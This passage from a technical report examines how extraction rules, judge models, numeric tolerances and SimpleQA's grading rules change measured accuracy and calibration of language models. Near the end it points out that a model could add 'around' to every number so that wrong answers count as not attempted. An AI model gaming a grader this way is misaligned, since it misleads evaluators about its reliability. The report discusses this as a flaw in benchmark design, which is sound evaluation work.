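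Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but concluded that naming a letter in the reasoning biases the later probabilities, and based their main results on stated confidence.

### Searching the text for a letter

Jo and colleagues tested five extraction rules on five open reasoning models and counted a response as wrong if the rule found no answer. The table shows their results for two of the models on MMLU-Pro. It also includes the harness's built-in rule and Answer Regeneration, a method described below. The last column is this report's own calculation and assumes that Qwen3-32B states 90% confidence in every answer.

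| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Confidence gap, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is" or "Answer:" | 13.0% | 15.3% | +74.7 |
| Letter in parentheses | 47.1% | 47.2% | +42.8 |
| Format requested in the prompt | 59.5% | 52.6% | +37.4 |
| Last single capital letter | 63.4% | 66.8% | +23.2 |
| Many variants of "the answer is" | 65.2% | 68.4% | +21.6 |
| Built-in MMLU-Pro rule | 69.4% | 72.1% | +17.9 |
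| Answer Regeneration | 72.6% | 77.0% | +13.0 |

Part of this spread probably arises because Jo and colleagues wrote their rules for MMLU. Most of the patterns they list match only the letters A to D, while MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. But the choice of rule also changed the ranking of the models on MMLU itself. Under the strictest rule, Qwen3-8B ranked above the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

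Qwen3-32B ended one response with "the correct answer is" and a boxed expression containing the option's text instead of its letter, and the rules gave different results. The strictest rule found nothing. A looser one took an answer from the middle of the reasoning, and the rule for the requested format extracted the option's text, which doesn't match a letter. The last-capital rule picked up a "C" that was a unit of measurement. Only the search for a letter in parentheses got the right result.

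Questions that ask for the incorrect option cause further errors, because a rule that searches for "correct" may extract an option that the model ruled out.

If no pattern matches, some harnesses pick an option at random. The code for *MMLU-Pro* (2024) does this after trying two patterns. *ABCD* (2026) describes a further pattern in that benchmark's code, which takes the last standalone letter from A to J. Because "I" is also a pronoun, a response that ends "I am not certain" would be recorded as choosing option I. Instead of picking at random, *ABCD* compares the last sentence of the response with the text of the options.

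### Requesting a format or leaving the model free

A benchmark can make the letter easier to find by asking for a fixed format, but this can hurt the model's performance, as the "Answer:" prompt seems to have done in mathematics. Jo and colleagues added the format that Qwen3's developers recommend for multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B scored 52.6% with this format and 68.4% with the ordinary prompt and the best of the other rules they tested. The scores alone don't show whether the model reasoned less well or ignored the instruction. On GSM8K, where the format was a boxed number, the same model scored higher with the instruction (93.5%) than without it (89.6%).

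The most reliable format is a letter with nothing before it, but then the model can't reason first. On MMLU, the five models scored 4 to 12 points lower when they answered without reasoning and the harness compared letter probabilities than when they reasoned first and the harness used the best extraction rule for each model.

Answer Regeneration avoids the choice by letting the model reason freely first and asking for the letter in a second step. The harness gives the model the question and its own response, adds "Answer:", and reads the letter from the new output. MMLU scores were 1 to 5 points higher than with the best rule for each model, and the three Qwen3 models ranked in order of size. Jo and colleagues also hand-labelled 300 responses on which the two methods disagreed, and regeneration matched the human labels far more often.

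The second step can also add an answer that the first response did not contain. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the responses reached the length limit before the reasoning ended, and regeneration produces a letter for those too. When Qwen3-8B performed the second step on a Llama model's responses, accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 68.8% when the Llama model performed it. Qwen3-8B may have been partly answering the questions itself. This matters for calibration because the regenerated letter may differ from the answer to which the model attached its confidence.

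An earlier alternative is a model trained only to extract answers. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained such extractors on 26,900 labelled responses. On new tasks, the smallest, with 500 million parameters, extracted 93.42% of answers correctly, compared with 74.38% for the best pattern-based harness. The extractor is given the question, the response and the possible answers, but isn't told which answer is correct. A judge usually is, so it may read the correct answer into a response that chose a different one.

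### When the judge accepts the wrong letter

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a judge can change the result even when the letters are easy to read. The study tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Aya families. One of its three benchmarks was MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU. It varied the question language, the requested answer language and the confidence prompt language across English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, which gives 216 combinations.

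The researchers instructed the model to start with exactly one letter and then justify it briefly. They then had the model check its full response and used the probability it assigned to "True" as the confidence value.

The responses were marked both by exact match, which compared the chosen letter with the reference, and by a judge model, M-Prometheus-14B. The judge was given the question, response and reference answer, and scored each response from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counting as correct. Average accuracy was 52.3% under exact match and 65.8% under the judge. The difference ranged from 0.2 points for Mistral-7B to 20.3 for Gemma-3-12B, which ranked fifth under exact match and second under the judge.

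In the mathematics experiments, the stricter rule was usually at fault, but here the judge was. In a sample that the researchers reviewed by hand, the judge marked 66.0% of the MMMLU responses correct, while the researchers marked only 37.9% correct. The judge had accepted 55 responses that chose a wrong option. Exact match agreed with the researchers' reading of the chosen option 98.1% of the time.

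One French question asks which statement about the division of an embryo's cells is not true. The reference answer is C, but Aya Expanse chose A and the judge gave it the top score. When the confidence prompt was in English, the model's probability of "True" was at least 99%, which makes the answer about 99 points overconfident under exact match and almost perfectly calibrated under the judge. When the prompt was in French, the probability was 0.2%, so the answer is almost perfectly calibrated under exact match and almost 100 points underconfident under the judge.

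Yeom and colleagues report calibration on MMMLU only under exact match, with an ECE of 0.369 and an AUROC of 0.691. Changing the mark on 1% of the answers can move the ECE by at most 0.01, so we can calculate limits for the ECE under the judge. If the judge only changed marks from wrong to right, it changed 13.5% of them, and the ECE would be between 0.234 and 0.504. If it also marked some correct letters wrong, it changed more marks and the range is wider.

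So if the judge's changes all went one way, calibration on MMMLU would still be poor after the change of grader, though the measured error could be much smaller. At the lower limit, MMMLU would go from the worst calibrated of the study's three benchmarks to the best, since the other two had ECEs of 0.270 and 0.287.

The judge's errors also differed by language. Accuracy was 19.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones under exact match, but only 3.8 points higher under the judge. The judge raised accuracy by 16 points more on Hindi questions than on English ones, and would hide that much more overconfidence in Hindi. Some of the exact-match gap comes from bad translations. Reviewers found major defects in up to 10 of the 24 Hindi items they checked and in 2 of the 24 English ones. The Hindi defects included fractions that had turned into dates.

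In this study, only 1.5% of the MMMLU responses lacked a final option, and leaving them out barely changed the ECE, from 0.369 to 0.367.

### Is an unreadable letter a wrong answer?

In other studies such responses are common enough to matter, and researchers disagree about how to count them. One view is that a model that can't give a readable letter has failed at something users need, much as the Open LLM Leaderboard's maintainers argued for mathematics. Yu and colleagues argue instead that a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning shouldn't count even an irrelevant response as an error, because such a response is a failure to follow instructions.

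Sometimes the evaluation software is at fault. *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (2025) reports that lm-evaluation-harness failed to parse more than 90% of Phi-4's responses on GPQA, a science benchmark. The harness had not put the questions into the conversation format that Phi-4 was trained on, and the model often returned nothing. Those blank responses don't measure the model's knowledge or its ability to follow a format.

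*MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, records instruction-following errors separately from reasoning errors. A response counts as an instruction-following error if a fallback parser also fails to extract an answer. This category includes sentences given where the prompt asked for a number, as well as responses such as "A or C". A calibration study should treat these two cases differently, because the sentence may contain a definite answer in the wrong form, while "A or C" provides no single choice to compare with the model's confidence.

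Michael and colleagues dropped every response that they could not parse, as well as 54 in which the model hedged with phrases like "maybe". To compare their 11 models on the same questions, they kept only the questions that every model had answered successfully. This reduced a set of 230 logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, to 86. One model's formatting failure could therefore remove a question for all the others. If failures were more common on hard questions, removing those questions would make the models look less overconfident than they were, because the study found overconfidence to be greatest on difficult tests.

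The next table shows how much the policy can change the confidence gap. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 ten-option answers. The harness can read 80 of them, and 72 of those are right. The columns give the gap if 18 or 10 of the 20 unreadable responses contain the right answer.

| Treatment of unreadable responses | 18 of 20 right | 10 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | +18 | +18 |
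| Pick a random option | +16 | +16 |
| Leave out | 0 | 0 |
| Read correctly by hand | 0 | +8 |

Counting unreadable responses as wrong overstates the gap in both cases. Leaving them out gives the right result in the first case but hides 8 points of overconfidence in the second. If a benchmark reports only the share of unreadable responses, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) does for a test of long tasks, readers can tell how large the problem could be. Someone has to read a sample of the failures to determine which column applies.

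The right result depends on what the confidence was about. Michael and colleagues asked for the probability "that your answer is correct", which doesn't include the chance that a parser will find it. A letter probability can't include that chance either, because the harness computes it only at a position where a letter is expected. Counting format failures as wrong answers therefore has the same flaw here as on the mathematics leaderboard. If a benchmark is meant to test whether a model can predict its success in an automated system, the prompt should include the rule that an unreadable answer counts as wrong.

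Yeom and colleagues' study has a different mismatch, because the model estimated the probability that its whole response was correct, including the justification, while exact match checked only the letter. Their human reviewers failed some responses that had the right letter but a false justification. If the model gives such a response a low probability, it agrees with the reviewers, but exact match counts it as underconfident.

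## Percentage tolerances in chart and science benchmarks

A number that a model reads off a chart or calculates from measurements will rarely match the reference exactly. Chart and science benchmarks therefore count an answer as right if it falls within a set distance of the reference, called the tolerance. Chart benchmarks usually set the tolerance at 5%, and the choice of percentage can determine whether a model looks overconfident.

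### Four rules for "close enough"

The table shows what four common kinds of rule would accept if the reference answer were 200.

| Rule | Condition | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute tolerance of 1 | \|answer − reference\| ≤ 1 | 199 to 201 |
| Relative tolerance of 5% | \|answer − reference\| ÷ \|reference\| ≤ 0.05 | 190 to 210 |
| Two significant figures | Both numbers round to the same two-figure value | 195 to just under 205 |
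| Order of magnitude | \|log₁₀(answer ÷ reference)\| ≤ 1 | 20 to 2,000 |

How strict an absolute tolerance is depends on the unit. A margin of 1 is reasonable for a distance of 200 kilometres, but it becomes a thousand times stricter if the benchmark converts the distance to metres.

A relative tolerance avoids this problem because the error and the reference change by the same factor. It fails on scales with an arbitrary zero, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the reference is 5 °C, an answer of 6 °C is 20% too high, so a 5% tolerance rejects it. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 41 and 42.8 degrees, which differ by 4.4%, so the same tolerance accepts the answer.

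The margin also vanishes as the reference approaches zero, and at zero the formula divides by zero. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) prevents the division by replacing any reference smaller than 0.00000001 with that value, but when the reference is zero, practically no answer except zero is marked right. On an axis from 0 to 100, a model that reads an empty bar as 0.1 is marked wrong, while one that reads a bar of 100 as 96 is marked right.

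For any count below 20, a 5% tolerance accepts only the exact number, but for a count of 200 it accepts an error of 10. The tolerance is also looser than it looks for quantities on a logarithmic scale. Five per cent of pH 7 is 0.35, which corresponds to a factor of 2.2 in hydrogen ion concentration. If the question asked for the concentration itself, the same rule would allow an error of only 5%.

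Rounding to significant figures before comparing answers can reject close values and accept ones that are further apart. At two figures, 2.449 and 2.451 round to 2.4 and 2.5 and don't match, although they differ by less than 0.1%, while 2.451 and 2.549 both round to 2.5 and match. Order-of-magnitude scoring suits rough estimates of very large or small quantities, but it is useless for most percentages because any answer from 5% to 100% would match a reference of 50%.

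### ChartQA's relaxed accuracy

The 5% margin in chart benchmarks comes from *PlotQA* (2019), a benchmark of questions about computer-generated plots. Methani, Ganguly and colleagues considered an exact match too strict for "numeric answers with floating point values" (numbers with a decimal part), so they accepted answers within 5%. Even with this margin, human annotators scored 80.47% on a sample of 5,860 questions, and most of their errors came from not reading a value precisely enough.

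In *ChartQA*, Masry, Do and colleagues (2022) adopted the margin for a benchmark of real charts and called the measure "relaxed accuracy". Their systems first extracted a data table from the chart image, and they intended the margin to allow for small errors in that step. But they applied it to numeric answers in general, including years.

The first sample question in the ChartQA paper is which year had the most divergent opinions about Brazil's economy, and the answer is 2015. A 5% tolerance accepts every year from 1915 to 2115, which probably includes every year on the chart. A stricter percentage would not help much, because even 1% allows an error of 20 years.

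On such questions, the false acceptance rate is close to 100%. Suppose a model picks the right year 40% of the time and states 70% confidence. It is 30 points overconfident, but relaxed accuracy would mark every answer right and make the model look 30 points underconfident. If a tenth of a benchmark's questions were like this, they would lower the overall confidence gap by 6 points.

Later benchmarks changed the rule in different ways. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that 1995 and 2008 count as the same answer under ChartQA's margin. It labels each question "Strict" or "Flex". Strict questions have a definite answer, such as a value printed on the chart, and allow no error, while Flex questions require an estimate and allow 5%. The Strict label also fixes the problem for numbers other than years. For example, ChartQA's second sample question asks for the peak of a line, which is 87. Relaxed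 accuracy accepts any whole number from 83 to 91, even if the chart prints 87 next to the line.

ChartMoE (2024) keeps a percentage tolerance but reports results under several margins. ChartQAPro, a harder successor to ChartQA by Masry, Islam and colleagues (2025), keeps 5% for most numbers and requires an exact match for years. It has no separate rule for counts or for reference values near zero. For text answers it gives partial credit based on spelling, so "Females" scores 0.86 when the reference is "Female". This complicates calibration, because it isn't obvious how to compare a model's probability of being right with a partial score.

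These revisions have not replaced the original rule. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning*, published in September 2026, still applies the plain 5% formula to ChartQA. *PlotGround* (2026), a benchmark based on figures from scientific papers, also uses 5%, but avoids most of the trouble because each question asks for a single plotted value, such as the height of a bar, and its software favours large, uncrowded marks.

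### The same answers at different tolerances

Suppose a model's estimates have relative errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, and the model states 70% confidence every time. The table shows how it would score under three tolerances.

| Tolerance | Measured accuracy | Confidence gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1% | 16% | +54 | 0.43 |
| ±5% | 68% | +2 | 0.22 |
| ±10% | 95% | −25 | 0.11 |

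The same answers look badly overconfident, nearly calibrated or clearly underconfident depending on the tolerance. Because every answer has the same confidence, the ECE is the size of the gap between that confidence and the accuracy, and it is lowest at a 5% tolerance. The Brier score keeps improving as the tolerance widens, even after the model becomes underconfident, because it also rewards accuracy.

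Real errors don't follow such a simple curve. *ChartAgent* (2025) presents a system that gives a language model tools for measuring bars, lines and pie slices, and compares the system with other models on the benchmark ChartBench at six tolerances. The paper reports only accuracy, so the gaps below are calculated here for a constant confidence of 70%.

| Tolerance | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o gap | ChartAgent accuracy | ChartAgent gap |
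|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39.2% | +30.8 | 40.2% | +29.8 |
| 1% | 42.1% | +27.9 | 59.8% | +10.2 |
| 3% | 46.5% | +23.5 | 67.8% | +2.2 |
| 5% | 54.5% | +15.5 | 71.4% | −1.4 |
| 10% | 57.8% | +12.2 | 76.6% | −6.6 |
| 15% | 63.5% | +6.5 | 79.5% | −9.5 |

ChartAgent and GPT-4o would look equally overconfident with a 0.1% tolerance. With a 1% tolerance, their overconfidence differs by almost 18 points, because about a fifth of ChartAgent's answers are off by 0.1% to 1%, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's. The effect of a tolerance therefore depends on how many of a system's answers are near misses, and it can change which of two systems looks better calibrated.

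The exact figures need some caution because DePlot, another model in the comparison, scores 41.39% at a tolerance of 5% but 40.33% at 10%. A wider tolerance accepts every answer that a narrower one does, so these two scores can't come from marking the same responses in the same way. GPT-4o converts each response and reference to a standard form before they are compared, for instance by turning "4K" into 4,000, and this step may have varied between runs.

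### Science benchmarks and the problem of units

In science problems, near misses often come from rounding. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) normally allows an error of 1% and finds that rounding in the printed answers explains much of the Claude models' typical error on beam problems. A rule that required more digits would have marked these rounded answers wrong.

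*WirelessBench* (2026), a benchmark of wireless network tasks, tested the effect of cutting the permitted error to 0.1%. GPT-4o's score fell from 68.00% to 51.82%, while the score of an agent that checked its answers with tools fell from 84.64% to 79.05%. If GPT-4o were 70% confident on average, the stricter rule would widen the gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 2 points to 18. *WirelessBench* argues that the strict rule treats harmless imprecision the same as dangerous errors of unit or magnitude, which would be marked wrong under any reasonable tolerance.

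Some benchmarks make order-of-magnitude errors hard to see. *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) collects college-level problems from textbooks and stores each answer as a decimal rounded to three places. It treats a power of ten as part of the unit, so 2.2 × 10⁻³¹ metres is stored as 2.2 with the unit "10⁻³¹ m". In one example, the correct ratio is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶, and GPT-4 calculates about 4.39. Its final answer appears as 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶, which makes an error of 16 orders of magnitude look like a factor of two. A 5% relative tolerance on the stored number still rejects this answer, but it would accept a calculated ratio of 2.1, which is also wrong by 16 orders of magnitude.

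Rounding the reference causes the opposite error. If a reference answer of 0.0014 is rounded to 0.001, a model that gives the exact value will be 40% off.

A tolerance also cannot fix a faulty question. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) reviews SciBench problems and identifies one whose answer is 27 or 113 kilojoules per mole, depending on how the reader interprets an unclear unit, and a probability problem whose reference answer is wrong.

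The name of a rule can be misleading, too. In *QCBench*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) marked answers to 350 chemistry problems with a "strict" grader and a "tolerance-based" one. They included the second because chemists accept small approximations, but its basic version allows a relative error of only one in a million, and its default version compares the number of decimal places. Grok-4 scored 46.1% with the strict grader and 43.3% with the tolerance-based one. Several other strong models also scored lower with the tolerance-based grader.

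### For and against a fixed percentage

Anyone can apply a fixed percentage tolerance to saved responses and get the same result, without the cost or errors of a judge. The tolerance also allows for differences that don't matter. When two people answered the same ChartQA questions, their answers matched exactly 61% of the time. A manual check that ignored typos and differences such as 86.33 versus 86.3 found 79% agreement on 500 questions.

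Defenders can also point out that model rankings often barely depend on the percentage. When *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) multiplied all its tolerances by up to 5, no two models changed places, and no model gained more than four correct answers. In *CausalVerify* (2026), where models write and run statistical analyses, rankings were almost the same for every tolerance from 10% to 100%.

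Calibration can still change with the tolerance when model rankings don't. Among the analyses in *CausalVerify* that ran successfully, 27.2% gave a wrong estimate at a tolerance of 10%, 15.5% at 50% and 14.1% at 100%. If the models' average confidence in these analyses were 80%, they would be 7 points overconfident at 10% but 4.5 points underconfident at the benchmark's default of 50%. The 100% tolerance is also lopsided, since it accepts almost any underestimate of an effect, down to zero, but rejects estimates more than double the true value.

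A tolerance can also let through wrong answers. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) compared its own grading of database questions with official grading. Its scorer accepted 19 answers that the official grading marked wrong and rejected none that it marked right. None of the 19 exactly matched the study's reconstructed reference answers, and they passed only because of the scorer's tolerance. These errors raised measured accuracy on the hard questions by 5.7 points for one version of the agent and 3.0 for another, and would hide the same amount of overconfidence.

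The main objection to a single percentage tolerance is that it can't suit printed labels, unlabelled bars, years and counts alike. EvoChart's two categories are a modest improvement, and some factual benchmarks go further by setting an accepted range for each question.

### Whether the model knows the tolerance

A stated confidence of 70% has no definite meaning unless the prompt gives the tolerance, and benchmark prompts often leave it out. ChartQAPro's prompts for direct answers and for step-by-step reasoning request a single word, number or phrase without units, but don't mention the 5% margin. The graduate student who provided the human baseline worked from the same prompts. Xie and colleagues tell the model which unit to use and where to put the number, but not how precise it must be. Omitting the tolerance does little harm when a benchmark measures only accuracy, since the best estimate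 is usually the same whatever the margin. But if researchers added a request for confidence to these prompts, the stated confidence would be hard to interpret.

Re-scoring at several tolerances doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same responses can be consistent with both good and poor calibration. In the worked example, measured accuracy equals the stated 70% at a tolerance of about 5.2%. The model is perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence refers to being within 5.2% of the correct answer, but it could instead refer to being within 1%, which would make the model greatly overconfident.

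A better prompt would ask for the probability that the answer is within 5% of the true value. It could also ask about 1% and 10%, to test whether the model's confidence rises with the tolerance, as it should. A model could give much the same information by answering with an interval instead of a single number.

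## SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified: rewriting the rule for numbers

SimpleQA is a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in October 2024. Its grader originally applied one general rule to every numeric answer. In September 2025, Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions. In this version, numeric answers have their own accepted ranges. Both versions have a separate grade for responses that don't commit to an answer, and some approximate numbers receive it.

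In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) wanted SimpleQA's questions to have a single, undisputed answer that would not change over time. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). About 33% of the answers are dates, 24% are people and 15% are numbers. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. This makes the benchmark difficult, and models tend to look more overconfident on difficult questions. In *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025), GPT-4o has an ECE of 0.45 on SimpleQA but 0.07 on TriviaQA, an easier benchmark.

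### Three grades

The grader is a language model that sees the question, the reference answer and the response. The examples below are for a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (Wout Weghorst).

| Grade | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The response contains the full reference answer and doesn't contradict it | "Wout Weghorst" |
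| Incorrect | The response contradicts the reference, even if it hedges | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | The response lacks the full reference answer but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. They combine the two in an F-score, which is their harmonic mean. If c answers are correct, i are incorrect and n are not attempted:

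F-score = 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n)

The judge seems to make few mistakes. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades. In another check, a person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the judge rejected 56 of the answers, 15 of them wrongly. If all the answers it accepted were right, its false rejection rate was about 1.6%. Wei and colleagues also estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for example because reputable sources disagree. The judge's instructions can affect measured calibration more than its mistakes do.

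### Stated confidence and answer frequency

In one of its two calibration tests, OpenAI asked models for a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. The prompt did not specify how precise a numerical answer had to be. All four models tested (GPT-4o, o1-preview and their smaller versions) overstated their confidence.

The other test used the frequency of an answer as the model's confidence. The researchers asked each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. The two roughly matched for o1-preview, which suggests good calibration. But the researchers grouped the answers by "string match" (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*, 2024), so two wordings of the same answer could count as different answers.

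Suppose a question asks for a date, and 80 of a model's 100 responses give the same one, 40 as "October 23, 2018", 25 as "23 October 2018" and 15 as "Oct 23, 2018". The other 20 give various other dates. The model's confidence is 80% if the researchers group responses by meaning, but 40% if they group them by exact string. The next table shows the confidence gap for ten questions with this pattern, depending on how many of the dates are right.

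| Dates that are right | Gap when grouped by meaning | Gap when grouped by string |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0 | −40 |
| 6 of 10 | +20 | −20 |
| 4 of 10 | +40 | 0 |
| 2 of 10 | +60 | +20 |

A model that is right on four of the ten dates is 40 points overconfident but looks perfectly calibrated under string matching.

Counting different wordings of the same answer separately can never raise measured confidence, because the largest group by meaning is always at least as large as the most common string. But it can change which answer ranks first. Suppose that, out of 100 responses, the right date appears in three wordings, with 20, 15 and 15 responses, and one wrong date appears 30 times in a single wording. Grouping by meaning gives the right date with 50% confidence, so the model looks 50 points underconfident on this question. String matching gives the wrong date with 30% confidence, so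 the model looks 30 points overconfident.

o1-preview may therefore be somewhat overconfident despite its good result. The size of the effect depends on how much the model varied its wording, which the prompt probably limited by asking for the answer in a fixed field.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Later studies used language models to group the responses. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define calibration relative to the grouping rule, so a model can be calibrated under one rule but not another. They drew 50 responses to each SimpleQA question and grouped them by meaning. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, while many instruction-trained models were overconfident. The base models were calibrated whether they answered in a short phrase or a full sentence.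 String matching would probably have made them look much less confident when they answered in full sentences, since two sentences rarely match word for word.

In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also took 50 responses per question and grouped them by meaning. Their results for the original SimpleQA are from May 2026.

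| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, answer frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.198 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.353 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.377 | 0.181 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.606 | 0.365 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.602 | 0.522 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer in 83.5% of its responses on average, so it was about 35 points overconfident by this measure. Its stated confidence was better calibrated. For the other four models, stated confidence was the worse calibrated of the two measures, but Wang and colleagues counted any unreadable stated confidence as 100%, which may have made it look worse.

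Answer frequency itself has a small upward bias. An answer can be the most frequent partly by luck, and its frequency in the same responses then overstates how often the model would give it again. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by choosing the answer from half of the responses and measuring its frequency in the other half. This lowered the ECE on SimpleQA by 0.02 or less for every model, so the bias explains little of the overconfidence in the table.

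No published study seems to have grouped the same SimpleQA responses both by string and by meaning, so the effect of OpenAI's choice is unknown.

### Correct to the last significant figure

The original SimpleQA instructions require a number to be "correct to the last significant figure" of the reference. In their example, where the reference is 120k citations, the judge should accept 115k and 124k, which round to 120k at two significant figures, and reject 113k.

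Under this rule, the tolerance depends on how many digits the source reported. A reference of 120k allows an error of about 4%, while a reference of 8,282 allows no error in a whole-number answer. The rule is also ambiguous for numbers that end in zeros, because 200 could have one, two or three significant figures. With one, the accepted range would be roughly 150 to 250, but with three, only 200 would be accepted.

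Another example in the instructions contradicts the rule. The question is about a person's height in metres, the reference is 1.73, and the judge is told to accept "1.75". The example is there to show that a response can leave out the unit, but it also shows that a number can be accepted when it differs from the reference in the last significant figure.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had the judge grade each response ten times, with a setting that made its output more random, and then read the responses whose grades varied most. Approximate numbers were a recurring problem. One question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer was 200 and the response was 180, which is right if 200 has one significant figure and wrong if it has two or three.

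### A range for each question

Haas and colleagues replaced the general rule with ranges written into the reference answers. They sorted 201 numeric questions into four classes:

| Class | Typical use | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Counts up to 50 and quantities that are exact by nature | 89 (44%) |
| About ±1% | Quantities from 51 to 10,000, such as lengths or votes | 84 (42%) |
| About ±5% | Quantities above 10,000, such as large populations or budgets | 12 (6%) |
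| Excluded | Codes, identifiers and data errors | 16 (8%) |

One question asks how many UN Volunteers served around the world in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282, and a model answered 8,333, which is 0.6% too high. The original judge marked this incorrect. The new range runs from 8,199 to 8,365, so the same answer now counts as correct.

The next table compares what the old and new rules accept. The last two rows are examples from the judge's instructions, not benchmark questions.

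| Reference | Old rule | New range |
|---|---|---|
| 8,282 volunteers | 8,282 | 8,199 to 8,365 |
| 2,111,578 visitors | 2,111,578 | 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 |
| 105 km | 105 | 103 to 107 |
| 120k citations | 115k to just under 125k | 118k to 122k |
| 1.73 m | 1.73, though the example accepts 1.75 | 1.72 to 1.74 |

Every new range is wider than the old rule allows, except the one in the 120k example, which is narrower. That example also doesn't follow the new classes, which would allow about 5% for a number of that size.

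Separate ranges avoid the worst problem with a fixed percentage in chart benchmarks, where a 5% margin accepts any year within a century of the right one. They also mean the judge only has to check whether a number lies between two others. But the allowed error jumps between classes, from about 100 for a reference of 10,000 to about 500 for a reference of 10,001. For numbers from 51 to 99, 1% is less than one, so a whole-number answer in that range must be exact.

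A range can also conflict with the question's wording. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the reference answer is 2,111,578. A model answered 2,111,532, which is only 46 too low, and rejecting that seems harsh. But the new range would also accept a round guess of 2.1 million. If a model gives that guess low confidence because the figure isn't exact, the new rule makes the model look underconfident.

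A range also cannot correct a wrong reference answer. One sample question asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, Malawi, but accepts answers from 33.7586 to 33.8022, which is the city's longitude. Lilongwe's latitude is about 14 degrees south, so a model that gives the right latitude with high confidence will be marked wrong and look overconfident.

Ranges also complicate calibration tests based on answer frequency. Suppose a model answers the UN question 100 times, with 40 responses of 8,282, 30 of 8,300 and 30 of 8,333. All 100 are correct under the new rule, but the most common answer makes up only 40% of responses, so the model looks 60 points underconfident. Grouping nearby numbers is difficult because two numbers can both match a third without matching each other, as 8,200 and 8,360 do with 8,280 under a 1% margin. A better measure would be the share of responses that fall within the accepted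 margin of the model's chosen answer.

### The effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro

After Haas and colleagues rewrote the numeric references, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4. The model attempts about 99% of questions, so its F-score is nearly the same as its accuracy. The increase therefore corresponds to about 20 more correct answers, or roughly one in ten of the numeric questions.

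Haas and colleagues did not measure the model's confidence. If confidence stayed the same, we calculate that the new ranges would lower the confidence gap by about 1.9 points across all questions and about 10 points on the numeric ones. The overall effect is small because four in five questions have no numeric answer, so a benchmark with mostly numeric answers would be much more sensitive to the change.

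The choice of questions had a larger effect than the new ranges. To keep the benchmark difficult, Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score fell to 55.6. If the model's confidence stayed the same, this would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy by more than the new ranges had narrowed it. Comparing a model's published scores on SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified therefore can't isolate the effect of the new ranges.

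### "100k" and "around 100k"

Both versions of the judge's instructions treat approximate answers differently from exact ones. If the reference is 120k, "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" count as not attempted, on the grounds that they "neither confirm nor contradict" the reference. That is clearly true of "more than 50k" but less clearly true of "around 100k", because the instructions don't specify how wide a range "around" covers.

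There is a good argument for grading a vague answer more leniently than a precise error, since its wording warns the reader not to rely on the exact figure. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that researchers should report confident errors separately from responses that express any kind of doubt, because a confident error gives the reader no reason to check it. They surveyed 24 researchers who had written hallucination papers, and 23 agreed that the two are different.

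But "around" expresses imprecision, not necessarily doubt. A model can answer "around 100k" with full confidence and still be wrong. SimpleQA also isn't as lenient with hedged names. It grades the answer that Obama's child may be called James as incorrect, despite the hedge.

The rule rewards models for making their numbers vague. The instructions allow hedges in correct answers, so "around 120k" would probably still be graded correct when the reference is 120k. A model could add "around" to every number, keep the credit for its right answers and have many of its wrong answers graded as not attempted.

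The table shows the possible effect on 100 numeric questions. The model gets 40 of them right and has 80% confidence in every answer.

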